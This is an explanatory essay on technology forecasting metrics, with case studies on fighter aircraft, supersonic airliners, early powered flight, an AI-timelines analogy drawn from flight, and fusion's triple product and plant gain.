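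In *Improving Time to Market Forecasts*, Inman, Anderson and Harmon (2005) used four attributes at once: top speed, flying hours between failures, payload, and the range of missiles that can hit targets beyond the pilot's sight. From 19 US fighters that first flew between 1944 and 1959, they predicted the first-flight dates of seven later ones, from the F-4E (1967) to the F-20 (1982).

They compared two methods. The first, a regression, finds the weighted sum of the four attributes that best matches the year of first flight. In their fit, one extra Mach number corresponds to about seven years of progress. The second draws a frontier of the best combinations of attributes that any fighter had achieved. When a new aircraft pushes the frontier out by a factor d after n years, the yearly rate of progress is d^(1/n). To predict a planned aircraft's first flight, they used the usual dating formula,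 with the aircraft's distance beyond the 1959 frontier as the gap and the average rate of progress as the growth factor.

The frontier method was wrong by 4.4 years on average and the regression by 6.5. With only seven aircraft, this is weak evidence that the frontier method is more accurate (p = 0.07). The comparison also doesn't test whether several attributes predict better than one, because both methods used the same four. Joseph Martino, whose earlier study supplied the regression, had chosen those attributes from 17 candidates using data on all 26 aircraft, including the seven that the methods were supposed to predict.

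A more basic problem is that neither method did as well as a constant guess. Inman and colleagues imagine an analyst in 1960 who knows the specifications of seven fighters that will appear over the next 22 years. If the analyst had ignored the specifications and guessed 1971, the middle of that period, for every aircraft, the average error would have been only 3.7 years. The regression dated six of the seven too early, which suggests that progress slowed after 1960 even on a measure that combined speed with other qualities. The test also covers only aircraft that flew, a limit similar to the one in Cho and Anderson's study of tanks, so it excludes the production version of the YF-12A, which never flew.

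### The supersonic airliner

Airliners had long reached the speeds of combat aircraft after a lag of some years, as companies adapted military engines and airframes for passengers. Hawxhurst reprinted a chart by the forecaster Robert Ayres that used this lag to predict airliner speeds from military jet speeds. The airliner trend ran up to Mach 2.7, the speed of a planned Boeing supersonic transport. Congress had ended that project three years before Hawxhurst's report appeared.

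President Kennedy had started the American programme in 1963. Boeing won the design competition in 1966, then found that its aircraft had become too heavy to fly far enough, and switched to a layout much like that of the losing design. The government planned to pay $1.3 billion for two prototypes and recover the money from royalties once Boeing had sold 300 aircraft. Critics in the Senate asked why Boeing did not borrow from a bank if the plane was such a good investment. Environmental groups joined them in 1969 and 1970, and in March 1971 the House of Representatives voted the project down 215 to 204.

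Physics, as well as the narrow vote, worked against supersonic airliners. An aircraft in level flight needs thrust equal to its weight divided by its lift-to-drag ratio. Above the speed of sound, it creates shock waves, which carry energy away and add drag. Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, had a ratio of about 7 at cruising speed, against about 17 for a Boeing 747, so it needed more than twice as much thrust per tonne.

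A faster aircraft can make more trips a day, which spreads its purchase price over more passengers. In *Aeronautical Technologies for the Twenty-First Century* (1992), a National Research Council committee weighed this advantage against fuel and maintenance, which cost more per seat-mile (one seat carried one mile) than on ordinary jets. The committee estimated that the market would be about 300 billion seat-miles a year if fares were 10% higher, but only about 200 billion if they were more than 20% higher. Travellers on discount economy tickets, about 40% of the market, would accept an increase of no more than 5 to 10%.

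The same shock waves reach the ground as a sonic boom. The chairman of American Airlines pointed out that a supersonic airliner leaving New York at midnight for California would wake ten million people. *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (Maharishi, 2026) reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, citing surveys of public opinion. Airliners could still fly supersonically over the ocean, but the ban reduced the number of profitable routes, and so the number of aircraft over which a manufacturer could spread its costs. Noise around airports and damage to the ozone layer from exhaust at high altitude were further problems.

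Concorde entered service in 1976 at about Mach 2, and airlines flew it until 2003. The committee called it a technical success but an economic failure that survived on very high fares and government subsidies. The Soviet Union's similar Tupolev-144 flew very little. Higher fuel prices made matters worse. The price of oil had been steady since 1947, and according to Invention & Technology, neither side in the American debate expected it to rise as it did in the 1970s.

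So the lag between military and civil aircraft gave a roughly correct date for a working supersonic airliner but was wrong about practical use. Earlier generations of airliners had become cheaper to run as they got faster, so speed was a fair proxy for what airlines wanted. Above Mach 1 it no longer was. An air force will pay a great deal for speed, but most passengers will pay perhaps a tenth more.

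Forecasters made a similar mistake two decades later. Studies for NASA in the late 1980s found a potential market for 600 to 1,500 supersonic airliners that could enter service around 2005, but none has entered service. A National Research Council committee called these projections optimistic and warned that existing technology could not produce a feasible aircraft.

### New attempts in 2026

The project furthest along is Overture, an airliner that the American company Boom Supersonic is designing. According to InternetUA's *Надзвукові пасажирські польоти можуть повернутися* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, it will carry 60 to 80 passengers at about 1,800 km/h and take around 3.5 hours from New York to London, compared with seven or eight for an ordinary jet. Boom chose a lower speed than Concorde's roughly 2,150 km/h partly because the engines then don't need afterburners, which burn extra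 fuel in the exhaust and are extremely loud.

Boom first ran a prototype of the engine's core on 21 November 2026. It started on the second attempt and reached 6,500 revolutions a minute in a short run. The core will also drive a 42-megawatt turbine that generates electricity for data centres, and Boom plans to sell this turbine before the aircraft engine is ready. Boom's small demonstrator jet, the XB-1, has already broken the sound barrier. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026), the jet has also achieved Mach cutoff, in which the atmosphere bends the sonic boom back upward before it reaches the ground. Mach cutoff works only at speeds slightly above Mach 1.

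The legal obstacle may soon shrink. In June 2026 the FAA proposed replacing the 1973 ban with a noise limit, and the government wants the new threshold by mid-2027 (King 2026, *Trump Administration Wants New Noise Threshold For Supersonic Planes By Mid-2027*). NASA is testing an aircraft that makes only a quiet "sonic thump" (Rowe 2026, *Duffy proposes rule for manufacturers to make civil supersonic aircraft*). Neither the noise limit nor the quieter aircraft would reduce fuel use per seat.

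Boom had aimed for 2029 for its supersonic airliner, Overture. Scott Kirby, the chief executive of United Airlines, said in October 2026, "It's not going to happen in '29", according to EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic's Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (2026). Kirby expects Overture to take longer but gave no new date.

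## Powered flight: engine weight and the problem of control

The aeroplane enters the vehicle speed record in 1903, when Wilbur and Orville Wright first flew one at about 30 mph. The earlier speeds don't indicate when that would happen. Engineers who wondered when people would fly looked instead at engine weight per horsepower, because an aeroplane has to lift its own engine, and an engine that is too heavy uses all its power lifting itself.

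### What engineers heard in 1901

Wilbur Wright's *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901) prints his 18 September lecture to the Western Society of Engineers, with an introduction by the society's president, Octave Chanute, an engineer who had built gliders. Chanute said that engineers who studied flight had soon concluded that the great obstacle was the lack of a light enough motor. Fifteen years earlier, the lightest steam engine, built for ships, had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower, and a locomotive 200. Since then, builders had produced steam motors at 10 pounds per horsepower and internal combustion engines at 12.5 to 15. Chanute now saw "some hope" that people would eventually fly, but said that the problem of stability had to be solved first.

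Wright sorted the difficulties of flight into three classes: the wings, the engine and propellers, and balancing and steering the machine. He said people already knew how to build good enough wings and engines, but not how to balance and steer. Once someone worked that out, he said, the age of flying machines would arrive, "for all other difficulties are of minor importance".

Chanute and Wright made both statements two years before the first flight, without hindsight. They agreed that engines were already light enough and that control was the missing factor. Neither gave the audience a date for powered flight.

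### How light the engine had to be

Chanute's figures can be used to try the dating formula. A fall from 60 pounds per horsepower to 10 in fifteen years is about 11% a year, which halves the weight every six years or so. The formula also needs a threshold, which can be taken from Wright's estimate of the engine he needed. His 1901 glider weighed 240 pounds with a man aboard and met 40 pounds of air resistance at 24 mph. Overcoming that resistance takes between two and three horsepower, but an engine adds weight and so requires more power. Wright thought a 6-horsepower engine weighing 100 pounds, or 17 pounds per horsepower, would be enough, and noted that several builders had already made motors at 9 pounds per horsepower.

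On Chanute's trend, engines would have reached 17 pounds in about 1897, six years before the Wrights flew. That is fairly close, but nobody could have made this prediction in 1886, because Wright's threshold came from gliders that did not exist yet. The trend is also rough, since Chanute's two figures compare a ship's engine with much lighter motors of a later type.

A short calculation shows where such a threshold comes from. It starts from the same rule as for Concorde, that thrust must equal weight divided by the lift-to-drag ratio, L/D. Suppose the aeroplane weighs W pounds without its engine, the engine weighs w pounds per horsepower, the speed is v feet per second, and the propellers turn a share η of the engine's power into thrust. One horsepower is 550 foot-pounds per second. Setting the power delivered equal to the power needed gives

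550 × η × P = (W + wP) × v / (L/D)

and solving for P, the horsepower required, gives

P = W / (550 × η × (L/D) / v − w)

For Wright's glider, L/D was 240/40, or 6, and v was 35.2. If η is 0.7, the first term in the denominator is about 66 pounds per horsepower. An engine heavier than that cannot lift even itself, however large it is. The best engine of 1886, at 60 pounds, just scrapes under the limit, but the machine would need 43 horsepower and an engine of more than 2,500 pounds. At 15 pounds per horsepower it needs about 5 horsepower and a 70-pound engine. At 2.4 pounds it still needs nearly 4 horsepower. (The formula assumes that extra wing area weighs nothing, which flatters the heavy engines.)

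Once an engine is comfortably below the limit, making it lighter helps very little. The limit depends on the quality of the wings as well as the engine, and halving L/D lowers it to 33 pounds per horsepower.

### A forecast from 1809

Forecasters had used this metric long before Chanute. George Cayley, an English baronet who experimented with gliders, wrote in *On Aerial Navigation* (1809) that practical flight only needed an engine with more power for its weight than "the animal system of muscles". He expected people to travel by air "soon", at 20 to 100 mph, and thought a light enough engine was already within reach. He sketched a one-horsepower steam engine that would do the work of six men and weigh at most 163 pounds, about as much as one man, including its burning coals and an hour's fuel and water.

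By Cayley's own figures, that engine could not have flown. He calculated that a 200-pound machine moving at 35 feet per second needed a pull of 21 pounds, which is 1.3 horsepower. One horsepower would therefore hold up about 150 pounds, a little less than the engine weighed. Cayley was also encouraged by reports that a Viennese watchmaker named Degen had risen into the air on artificial wings, but the reports omitted the balloon that carried most of Degen's weight.

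In 1853 Cayley was still waiting for a suitable engine. *The Rise of the Flying Machine*, a history of early aviation, quotes his proposal that a French society start cheap experiments with winged craft "whenever a first mover, combining sufficient power" for its weight became available. Power relative to weight was a sensible metric, but he misjudged both the threshold and the engines, and the powered flight he had expected "soon" took 94 years to arrive.

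### Learning to balance

Air pushes on a wing as if at a single point, the centre of pressure, while the machine's weight acts at its centre of gravity. The machine stays level only while the two line up. On a flat surface facing the wind, the centre of pressure is in the middle, but it moves towards the front edge as the surface tilts, and every gust moves it again. Wright demonstrated this instability by dropping a sheet of paper, which darts about instead of settling.

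Otto Lilienthal, a German glider pilot, dealt with the shifting centre of pressure by hanging beneath the wings and throwing his body towards it. He made about 2,000 glides this way, a few of them longer than 1,000 feet, and died after a fall in 1896. Wright credited him with being the first to see that balance was the first problem to solve, not the last. The Wrights calculated that Lilienthal had spent only about five hours in the air over five years, about ten seconds at a time. They thought nobody would send a cyclist into city traffic after so little practice, and decided that lack of practice was the main reason the problem was still unsolved.

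Hiram Maxim, best known for the machine gun, began with the engine, and he had more than enough power nine years before anyone flew. His steam-driven machine is evidently the 8,000-pound one that Wright said lifted itself and reached 30 to 40 mph, but failed because nobody could balance or steer it. (Wright's printed text dates this to 1884, but also says that nearly eight years had passed. Maxim's trial was in 1894.) *The Vertical Type*, a chapter on early aircraft engines, says Maxim's two engines together weighed 640 pounds and developed 362 horsepower, which is less than 2 pounds per horsepower without the boiler. The complete machine weighed 22 pounds per horsepower, while the aeroplane Wright sketched in 1901, at 340 pounds and 6 horsepower, would have weighed 57.

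The Wrights had the pilot control the aircraft by moving its surfaces instead of swinging his body. The forward elevator, a small horizontal surface in front of the wings, pushed the nose up or down depending on which way the pilot curved it. For sideways balance they used wing warping, in which the pilot twisted the wings so that one tip met the air at a steeper angle than the other. The steeper side produced more lift, which made the machine roll. The pilot could use this to level the wings after a gust or to bank into a turn.

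In 1900 the Wrights planned to practise for hours at a time by flying a glider like a kite, with a man aboard, in the steady winds of Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. According to published tables of wing lift, a 21 mph wind would hold the glider up with its wings tilted by 3 degrees, but it took about 25 mph and nearly 20 degrees. They got about two minutes of gliding that season, although the controls worked better than they expected.

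The Wrights' next glider had 308 square feet of wing, about twice as much as Lilienthal's, and a deeper curve. On its first day, the pilot needed the full range of the elevator to avoid diving into the sand or climbing until the glider stalled, whereas in 1900 a quarter of that movement had given better control. The Wrights took off the upper wing and flew the lower one as a kite. It pulled upward in light winds and downward in strong ones, which showed that as the angle of a curved wing becomes small, the centre of pressure stops moving forward and moves quickly backward. The elevator, built to counter a forward movement, was making control worse. They flattened the ribs with wire, and soon made glides of up to 389 feet and flew in winds of nearly 27 mph.

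The lift was still only about a third of what the tables predicted. Wright traced this to several errors that multiplied. The wind gauge read almost 15% high, and lift depends on the square of the speed. The accepted value for the pressure of wind on a flat plate was at least 20% too high, and Lilienthal's figure for a curved wing at 3 degrees was almost 50% too high. Correcting these three errors reduced the expected lift to about 42% of the original prediction, and stacking one wing above the other reduced it somewhat further. Wright therefore reported that the best available wing data were badly wrong in the same lecture where he described wings as more or less solved.

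That winter the brothers measured small wing shapes in a wind tunnel, and in 1902 they built a third glider with much better wings. They also gave it a vertical tail, although Wilbur Wright had told the engineers that gliders could safely do without one. When a wing is warped, the side that lifts more also drags more, which swings the nose the wrong way. The Wrights fixed this by making the tail a movable rudder. They made hundreds of glides that autumn, and only then began building an engine.

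### The better engine and the worse aeroplane

In 1896, Samuel Langley, an astronomer who ran the Smithsonian Institution in Washington, flew an unmanned steam-powered model 3,300 feet. Smithsonian magazine's *This Odd Early Flying Machine Made History* gives its weight as 25 pounds. The US War Department then paid Langley $50,000 to build a version that could carry a person, the Great Aerodrome. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Aerodrome Fraud* (2013), Langley did not know how much power it would need, so he sought as much as possible.

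The engine took about five years to develop. Langley ordered one of at least 12 horsepower and no more than 120 pounds from Stephen Balzer, a New York inventor, whose design never produced more than 8 horsepower. Langley's assistant Charles Manly rebuilt it, and by March 1903 it produced 52 horsepower and weighed 120 pounds, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Langley's Feat—and Folly*. No engine had a better power-to-weight ratio until 1906, according to Google Arts & Culture's caption for the engine.

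The Wrights' engine was modest by comparison. Charles Taylor, the mechanic from their bicycle shop, had the parts made from rough sketches and first ran it in February 1903. Museums Victoria gives its weight as 140 pounds and its output as a little over 11 horsepower. *Wright Engines & Props*, a page on the brothers' motors, lists 12 horsepower at the start, falling as the engine warmed up, and a weight of about 180 pounds with water and oil. Accounts of Manly's engine also differ. *Fabricated-steel engine construction*, a note on engine history, puts its weight at 151 pounds. Whichever weights one uses, Manly's engine was four to six times better by the metric.

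| | Langley's Great Aerodrome | Wright Flyer |
|---|---|---|
| Engine power | 52 hp | about 12 hp |
| Engine weight | 120–151 lb | 140 lb, or 180 lb with water and oil |
| Weight per horsepower | 2.3–2.9 lb | 12–15 lb |
| Control system | tail that moved only up and down, rudder amidships | wing warping, forward elevator, rear rudder |
| Pilot's practice | none in the air | three seasons of gliding |
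| Structure | enlarged copy of a model | braced biplane, refined on three full-size gliders |
| Result | fell into the Potomac River on 7 October and 8 December 1903 | four flights on 17 December 1903, the longest 59 seconds |

Langley had scaled up a model with 14-foot wings to a machine with 50-foot wings, about 3.6 times larger in every dimension. Weight grows with the cube of size, so it rises about 47-fold, but the cross-section of each strut grows only with the square, about 13-fold. Every part therefore carries about 3.6 times the stress. A catapult was to launch the machine, whose main wing spar was about as thick as a broom handle, according to Tom Crouch, a curator at the National Air and Space Museum.

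Langley's team blamed the October crash on the catapult, and the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *The Aerodrome* also gives a snag on the catapult as the apparent cause. Crouch mainly blames the weak structure. Photographs show the front wing collapsing at launch in October and the rear of the machine crushed in December, and a snag could hardly explain both failures. In 1914 the aircraft builder Glenn Curtiss, who wanted to defeat a patent suit by the Wrights, rebuilt the wreck with new bracing and eventually a new engine. It made only short hops, and one ended with its rear wings collapsing. The Smithsonian displayed the machine for years as the first aeroplane capable of flight and withdrew the claim in 1942.

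The Aerodrome broke before anyone could find out whether its pilot could steer it, so its failure is better evidence of inadequate structure than of inadequate control, although people often tell the story as one of power against control. Control would probably have been the next problem. The rudder was placed where it had little effect, according to Smithsonian magazine, and Manly, the pilot, had never flown anything.

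The Flyer, which flew for 59 seconds in December 1903, was a working example but not yet a practical aeroplane. The Wrights needed two more seasons to build an aeroplane that could turn circles and stay up for more than half an hour. The US Army bought its first aeroplane in 1909.

### Bird muscle and the decade of flight

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, drew a different lesson from these events. Kokotajlo plotted the power-to-weight ratios of historical engines by year, using data that an assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, had collected, and compared them with the ratio for bird muscle. Engines matched bird muscle at about the time the Wrights flew. Kokotajlo concluded that engine power determined the decade in which people would first fly, and that insight and experiment determined only who would do it first.

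The essay presents this as a debate in the late 1800s between two invented characters. Shorty thinks a flying machine will follow within a few years of engines matching bird muscle. Longs replies that nobody understands how birds soar or steer, that birds flap while the proposed machines do not, and that evolution took billions of generations to produce flight. Shorty predicts the date correctly even though Longs's claims are all true.

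Kokotajlo explains why with two arguments. The first is that brute force makes design easier. An engine with 100 times the power for the same weight would let crude, wasteful designs work, and these are easier to find, though it would not rescue a bad design such as Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine. The second is that evolution produces complicated and efficient animals whether or not something simple would do. Aeroplanes, for example, never needed a bird's energy efficiency, or its ability to flap or to take off from rough ground. A brain ten times larger would use far more energy and make birth harder, so natural selection favours clever shortcuts over size. The brain would look just as intricate even if a simple artificial network ten times its size could match it, so its intricacy is almost no evidence that matching it is hard.

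The purpose of all this is to predict when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. In the modern half of the debate, Shorty's threshold is enough computing power to train an artificial neural network the size of a human brain for a human lifetime. Ajeya Cotra's compute forecast, which Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* summarises as a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052, also uses the brain as an anchor. Kokotajlo does not claim that AI will arrive when computers pass Shorty's threshold, and calls the case of flight weak evidence that it will.

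### How well the argument holds up

The graph is a retrodiction, since the date of powered flight was already known. Kokotajlo did have the hunch about power-to-weight before looking up any numbers, which is better than trying metrics until one fits. Of the people discussed here, only Cayley made Shorty's forecast in advance. He used muscle in general as his threshold, and saw no proof that a man was weaker than a bird, weight for weight. Kokotajlo estimates that human muscle at its best has about a tenth of the power of bird muscle. On Chanute's trend, a tenfold improvement takes 19 years, so choosing the wrong animal would shift the forecast by about that much.

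The data are also thin. Nanjajjar could not find power or weight for many of the engines, and most of the steam figures use the weight of the whole locomotive. Kokotajlo guesses that the engine was half of it. The bird-muscle benchmark comes from one species. Kokotajlo says that the graph would look basically the same if the average bird were twice or half as strong, which is fair for a claim about decades. Doubling or halving the benchmark shifts the date by about six years in either direction.

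It is harder to decide which engines to count. Maxim's complete machine weighed 22 pounds per horsepower in 1894, and its engines alone were far lighter per horsepower than the Flyer's, so the best engine in existence passed the threshold years before anyone flew. The timing looks much better for Kokotajlo if only engines on sale count. European manufacturers told Manly in 1900 that they could not build a 12-horsepower engine weighing less than 100 kilograms, or about 18 pounds per horsepower, which is almost exactly what Wright thought sufficient. Commercial makers also discouraged the Wrights.

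Gliders complicate the argument because they need no engine. The Wrights' were made of wood, cloth and wire, and nothing in the engine trend prevented someone from building similar ones decades earlier. If someone had, the date of powered flight would have depended on when engines became light enough. Instead, control and engines were ready within months of each other. Perhaps that was partly luck. But Chanute told the engineers that lighter motors had greatly changed the outlook for their profession, and a metric that nears its threshold may well attract people who solve the remaining problems.

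The best evidence for Kokotajlo's view is how quickly the Wrights solved control. They built their first full-size glider in 1900 and had a controllable one by 1902, while also running a bicycle business. In Paris in 1906, Alberto Santos-Dumont flew 220 metres in an aeroplane with a 50-horsepower engine and poor controls. Europeans had heard about the Wrights' gliders from Chanute, so his flight was not wholly independent, but it suggests that without the Wrights someone would have flown within a few years.

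But only people who made control their main goal achieved it quickly. Maxim and Langley each spent years and a great deal of money on power, and built superb engines for machines that could not fly. An observer following the metric in 1903 would have expected Langley to succeed first.

Their failures do not refute the claim about brute force, since Kokotajlo meant engines 100 times better. The horsepower formula even supports the claim. With an engine as light as Langley's, a machine of Wright's size could fly on 28 horsepower even with a very poor L/D of 1. But extra power does nothing to balance a machine. Kokotajlo's example of a crude design is a U-shaped craft with a low centre of gravity and a rotor on each tip. The low centre of gravity would do little to keep it upright, because the rotors tilt with the body. The most similar craft in use today, the small four-rotor drone, stays level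 only because sensors and a computer adjust its rotors many times a second.

Kokotajlo asks anyone who says AI is missing some feature of the brain to show both that AI needs the feature and that nobody will supply it soon. For example, Kokotajlo sketches a good argument that AI needs data efficiency, the ability to learn a lot from each data point, and will lack it for decades. Kokotajlo isn't persuaded, though, and suspects that someone in 1895 could have made an equally plausible argument about controlling aircraft and been wrong.

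That person would have been right about the need for control but wrong about how long it would take, which was very hard to judge at the time. By the end of the 1901 season Wilbur Wright knew as much about controlling a glider as anyone alive. Yet in a 1908 speech he recalled telling Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years.

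## Fusion power: the triple product and the power plant

Unlike Wilbur Wright, who was too pessimistic about flight, fusion researchers have usually been too optimistic about fusion power, although they had a better metric than engine weight. Nuclear fusion, which powers the Sun, releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei into heavier ones. Most projects plan to fuse deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Physicists have known since the 1950s what conditions this fuel must reach. For decades their experiments approached those conditions about as fast as computer chips improved, but no fusion plant has yet supplied electricity.

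### The Lawson criterion

Nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide at great speed, which requires a temperature above 100 million degrees. At that heat the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have come loose from their nuclei. Fusing a deuterium nucleus with a tritium nucleus releases 17.6 MeV. A neutron carries 14.1 MeV out of the plasma, and a helium nucleus with the other 3.5 MeV stays and heats it. If the helium heats the plasma as fast as the plasma loses heat, the reaction sustains itself, a state physicists call ignition.

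The British engineer John Lawson worked out the requirements in 1955. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) sets out the reasoning, which starts from the plasma's density n (nuclei per cubic metre), temperature T, and energy confinement time τ. The confinement time is the plasma's heat divided by the rate at which that heat leaks away, so a well-insulated plasma has a long one.

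Fusion takes two nuclei, so the heating grows with the square of the density. Per cubic metre it is n²/4 × R × E, where R measures how readily nuclei fuse at a given temperature and E is the helium's 3.5 MeV. The plasma contains 3nT of heat and loses 3nT/τ every second. Setting the two equal gives

nτ = 12T / (R × E)

and multiplying both sides by T gives

nTτ = 12T² / (R × E)

Between about 10 and 20 keV (a thousand electronvolts, or 1 keV, is about 12 million degrees), R grows roughly as T², so the right-hand side hardly changes. The triple product nTτ must therefore reach about 3 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³ throughout this range. The threshold is higher in a real plasma, because its edge is cooler than its centre and impurities radiate heat away. *Too cheap to meter?* (2026), a study of fusion costs, puts it at 6 × 10²¹.

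Multiplying density, temperature and confinement time makes sense because density and confinement time can compensate for each other. A thin plasma that holds its heat for seconds can do as well as a dense one that loses it almost at once. A low temperature can't always be offset this way, because below 4.3 keV a deuterium–tritium plasma radiates more heat than the helium from fusion supplies, however dense it is. Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, therefore tell readers to check the temperature behind any claimed triple product.

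### Faster than Moore's law, then flat

Wurzel and Hsu collected published results from experiments going back to the 1950s. The table shows some of their figures for tokamaks, ring-shaped machines that hold the plasma in place with magnetic fields. The last two rows are projections.

| Tokamak | Year | Temperature (keV) | Confinement time (s) | Triple product (10²⁰ keV·s/m³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
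| T-3 (Soviet Union) | 1969 | 0.3 | 0.003 | 0.0002 |
| PLT (US) | 1976 | 1.5 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Alcator C (US) | 1984 | 1.5 | 0.05 | 1.2 |
| JET (Europe) | 1991 | 18.6 | 0.8 | 6.1 |
| TFTR (US) | 1995 | 43 | 0.28 | 7.9 |
| Alcator C-Mod (US) | 2016 | 2.5 | 0.05 | 0.7 |
| JET (Europe) | 2021 | 11 | 0.23 | 2.2 |
| SPARC (US) | 2027 | 20 | 0.77 | 62 |
| ITER (international) | 2039 | 20 | 3.7 | 74 |

From T-3 to TFTR, the record triple product rose about 40,000-fold in 26 years, doubling every 1.7 years. Fusion scientists often compare this growth with Moore's law, which was slightly slower. TFTR's result of February 1995 was still the tokamak record in the 2025 update. ITER's web page *Fusion Energy* instead credits Japan's JT-60 with the highest triple product. The disagreement probably comes from different ways of calculating confinement time while a plasma is still heating up.

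The slowdown began well before 1995. The record doubled about every 14 months from 1969 to 1984, but only about every four years from 1984 to 1995. In 1984, the dating formula would have predicted ignition conditions in about 1991, using the growth since 1969 and a threshold of 6 × 10²¹. In 1995, using the average growth since 1969, it would have predicted 2000.

### Thirty years away

The published forecasts seem to have rested on expert judgement or official plans, not on this curve. According to *History of Prime Movers and Future Implications* (2021), a 1960 report forecast that Europe would have about 250 fusion plants within 20 years. In February 1968 the physicist David Rose told Science News that full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might reach the grid 20 to 30 years after that, so between 1993 and 2003.

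In October 1980, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 96-386* (1980) called for an engineering test device by 1990 and a demonstration power plant at the turn of the century. President Carter (1980), in *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980 Statement on Signing H.R. 6308*, spoke of "considerable confidence" that controlled fusion was achievable. Physics Today (1980) reported that the Department of Energy had opposed an earlier bill, which called for the test device by 1987, as unrealistically ambitious. The United States built neither the test device nor the demonstration plant.

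Private companies have done no better so far. Manheimer (2024), in *Fusion It is time to color outside the lines*, lists promises they did not keep: by 2017 Helion was to produce as much fusion energy as it put into its plasma, Tri Alpha was to have a working commercial reactor between 2015 and 2020, and Lockheed said in 2014 that it would have a prototype in five years.

The joke is that fusion is always 30 years away. Takeda (2023) tested this on publications since 1985 and found that the expected wait for a demonstration peaked at 29.2 years in 2006. In Gizmodo, Takeda, who also works for a fusion start-up, says the expected wait fell from 28.3 years two decades ago to 17.8 years now, and counts this as progress. But the wait shrank by only about ten years over those two decades, so the expected date slipped by about ten years.

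### Why the curve went flat

Hetman's advice to look at what drives a trend works well here, because the triple product separates into its factors. Between T-3 and TFTR, the temperature rose 143-fold, the confinement time 93-fold and the density only threefold. A tokamak gains from a higher triple product only between about 10 and 30 keV, and TFTR was already at 43 keV, so any further gain had to come from density and confinement time.

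The most reliable way to lengthen the confinement time is to build a bigger machine, since heat takes longer to escape from a thicker plasma. In the simplest model, confinement time grows with the square of the machine's size and the amount of material with the cube. ITER, the international tokamak under construction in southern France, needs 13 times TFTR's confinement time. *History of Prime Movers and Future Implications* puts its cost at $22 billion. JET, which started in 1983, remained the world's largest tokamak for 40 years, and the record stalled partly because nobody built a larger one.

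Many fusion researchers blame insufficient funding for the delay in fusion power. *Energy Balance Within Thermonuclear Reactors* (2021) gives estimates of what success would have cost: $9 billion a year for 11 years, $4.5 billion for 14 years, or $3 billion for 26 years. The United States spent about $1 billion a year between 1975 and 1982, and $300 to $400 million a year between 2000 and 2012. According to a 1976 plan, funding at such levels would never produce a reactor.

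This defence is plausible, but it makes the early forecasts conditional on budgets that no government provided, so it can't be tested. Money also doesn't explain all of ITER's delays. In 2022 its engineers found cracked cooling pipes and misshapen edges on large parts that had already arrived, and had to repair them. *Energy Balance Within Thermonuclear Reactors* cites a 2011 source that gave 2026 as ITER's start date and a 2018 source that gave 2035. Wurzel and Hsu now expect it to reach full performance in 2039. If all three dates refer to the same milestone, it has been delayed by almost a year for every year that has passed.

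### What the triple product misses about gain

The usual measure of an experiment's success is scientific gain, the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to the fuel. A gain of 1 is scientific breakeven. The triple product is only a rough guide to gain. TFTR's record plasma produced 2.8 megawatts of fusion power from 17 megawatts of heating, a gain of 0.16. In 1997 JET had a lower triple product but produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 26 megawatts of heating, a gain of about 0.6, which Wurzel and Hsu list as the highest for any tokamak.

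Lasers reached breakeven first. The National Ignition Facility (NIF), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, fires 192 beams into a small metal can that holds a capsule of fuel. The can turns the light into X-rays, which blast off the capsule's surface and drive the rest inward. The fuel then burns at very high density in about a tenth of a billionth of a second. The laboratory's director, Kim Budil, described the long wait for breakeven at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026). Some sixty years earlier, John Nuckolls, who had the idea, estimated that the laser would need about 1,000 joules, but it took two million. A forecaster who extended the trend in laser energy to Nuckolls's threshold would have been eleven doublings short of the energy required.

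NIF's results also show a flaw in the triple product as a metric. In 2017 one shot reached 1.7 × 10²² and released 53 kilojoules. In August 2021 another reached only 1.6 × 10²² but released 1.3 megajoules, 25 times as much, because its fuel was more than twice as hot and began to heat itself. Better shots since then have had lower triple products, because fuel that ignites flies apart sooner. Wurzel and Hsu stopped plotting NIF's triple product at the 2021 shot. Their threshold still predicted ignition well, since that shot ignited after crossing the line they had calculated for its temperature.

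In December 2022 NIF put 2.05 megajoules of laser light into a target and got 3.1 megajoules out, a gain of 1.5. Its best shot, in April 2025, produced 8.6 megajoules from 2.1, a gain of 4.13. Between 2013 and 2025 the yield rose about 600-fold while the laser energy barely changed, so most of the progress came from better targets and better control of the implosion.

### From scientific gain to plant gain

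Scientific gain excludes the electricity needed to run the machine. *Achieving target gain 1.5 in fusion experiments at the NIF* (Kritcher, 2023) reports that the 2022 shot drew more than 300 to 400 megajoules from the grid, so the fusion energy was about 1% of the electricity used. A power plant also loses about two thirds of its heat when it makes electricity.

Engineering gain, or plant gain, counts both losses. It is the electricity the plant sends to the grid divided by the electricity it uses on itself. If the heating system turns a share a of its electricity into energy in the fuel, and the turbines turn a share b of the heat into electricity, then

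plant gain = a × b × (Q + 1) − 1

where Q is the scientific gain. The formula ignores pumps, refrigeration and other loads. For NIF, a is about 0.006 and b would be about one third, so a plant built around that laser would need a scientific gain of roughly 500 just to power itself. NIF's designers never meant it to make electricity. Its main job is to study nuclear weapons without testing them, and newer lasers could be far more efficient.

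Wurzel and Hsu think a practical plant needs a scientific gain of at least 20 with magnets or 100 with lasers. The formula helps explain why. A scientific gain of 20 with a 50% efficient heating system yields a plant gain of 2.5, and a gain of 100 with a 10% efficient laser yields about the same. ITER aims for a scientific gain of 10, which would give a plant gain of about 0.8. It will not generate electricity, but if it did, its 500 megawatts of fusion heat would make about 170 megawatts of electric power. *Fusion breeding and pure fusion development perceptions and misperceptions* (2022) estimates that it would need five or six times the power to match an ordinary power station.

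### Fuel, walls and running time

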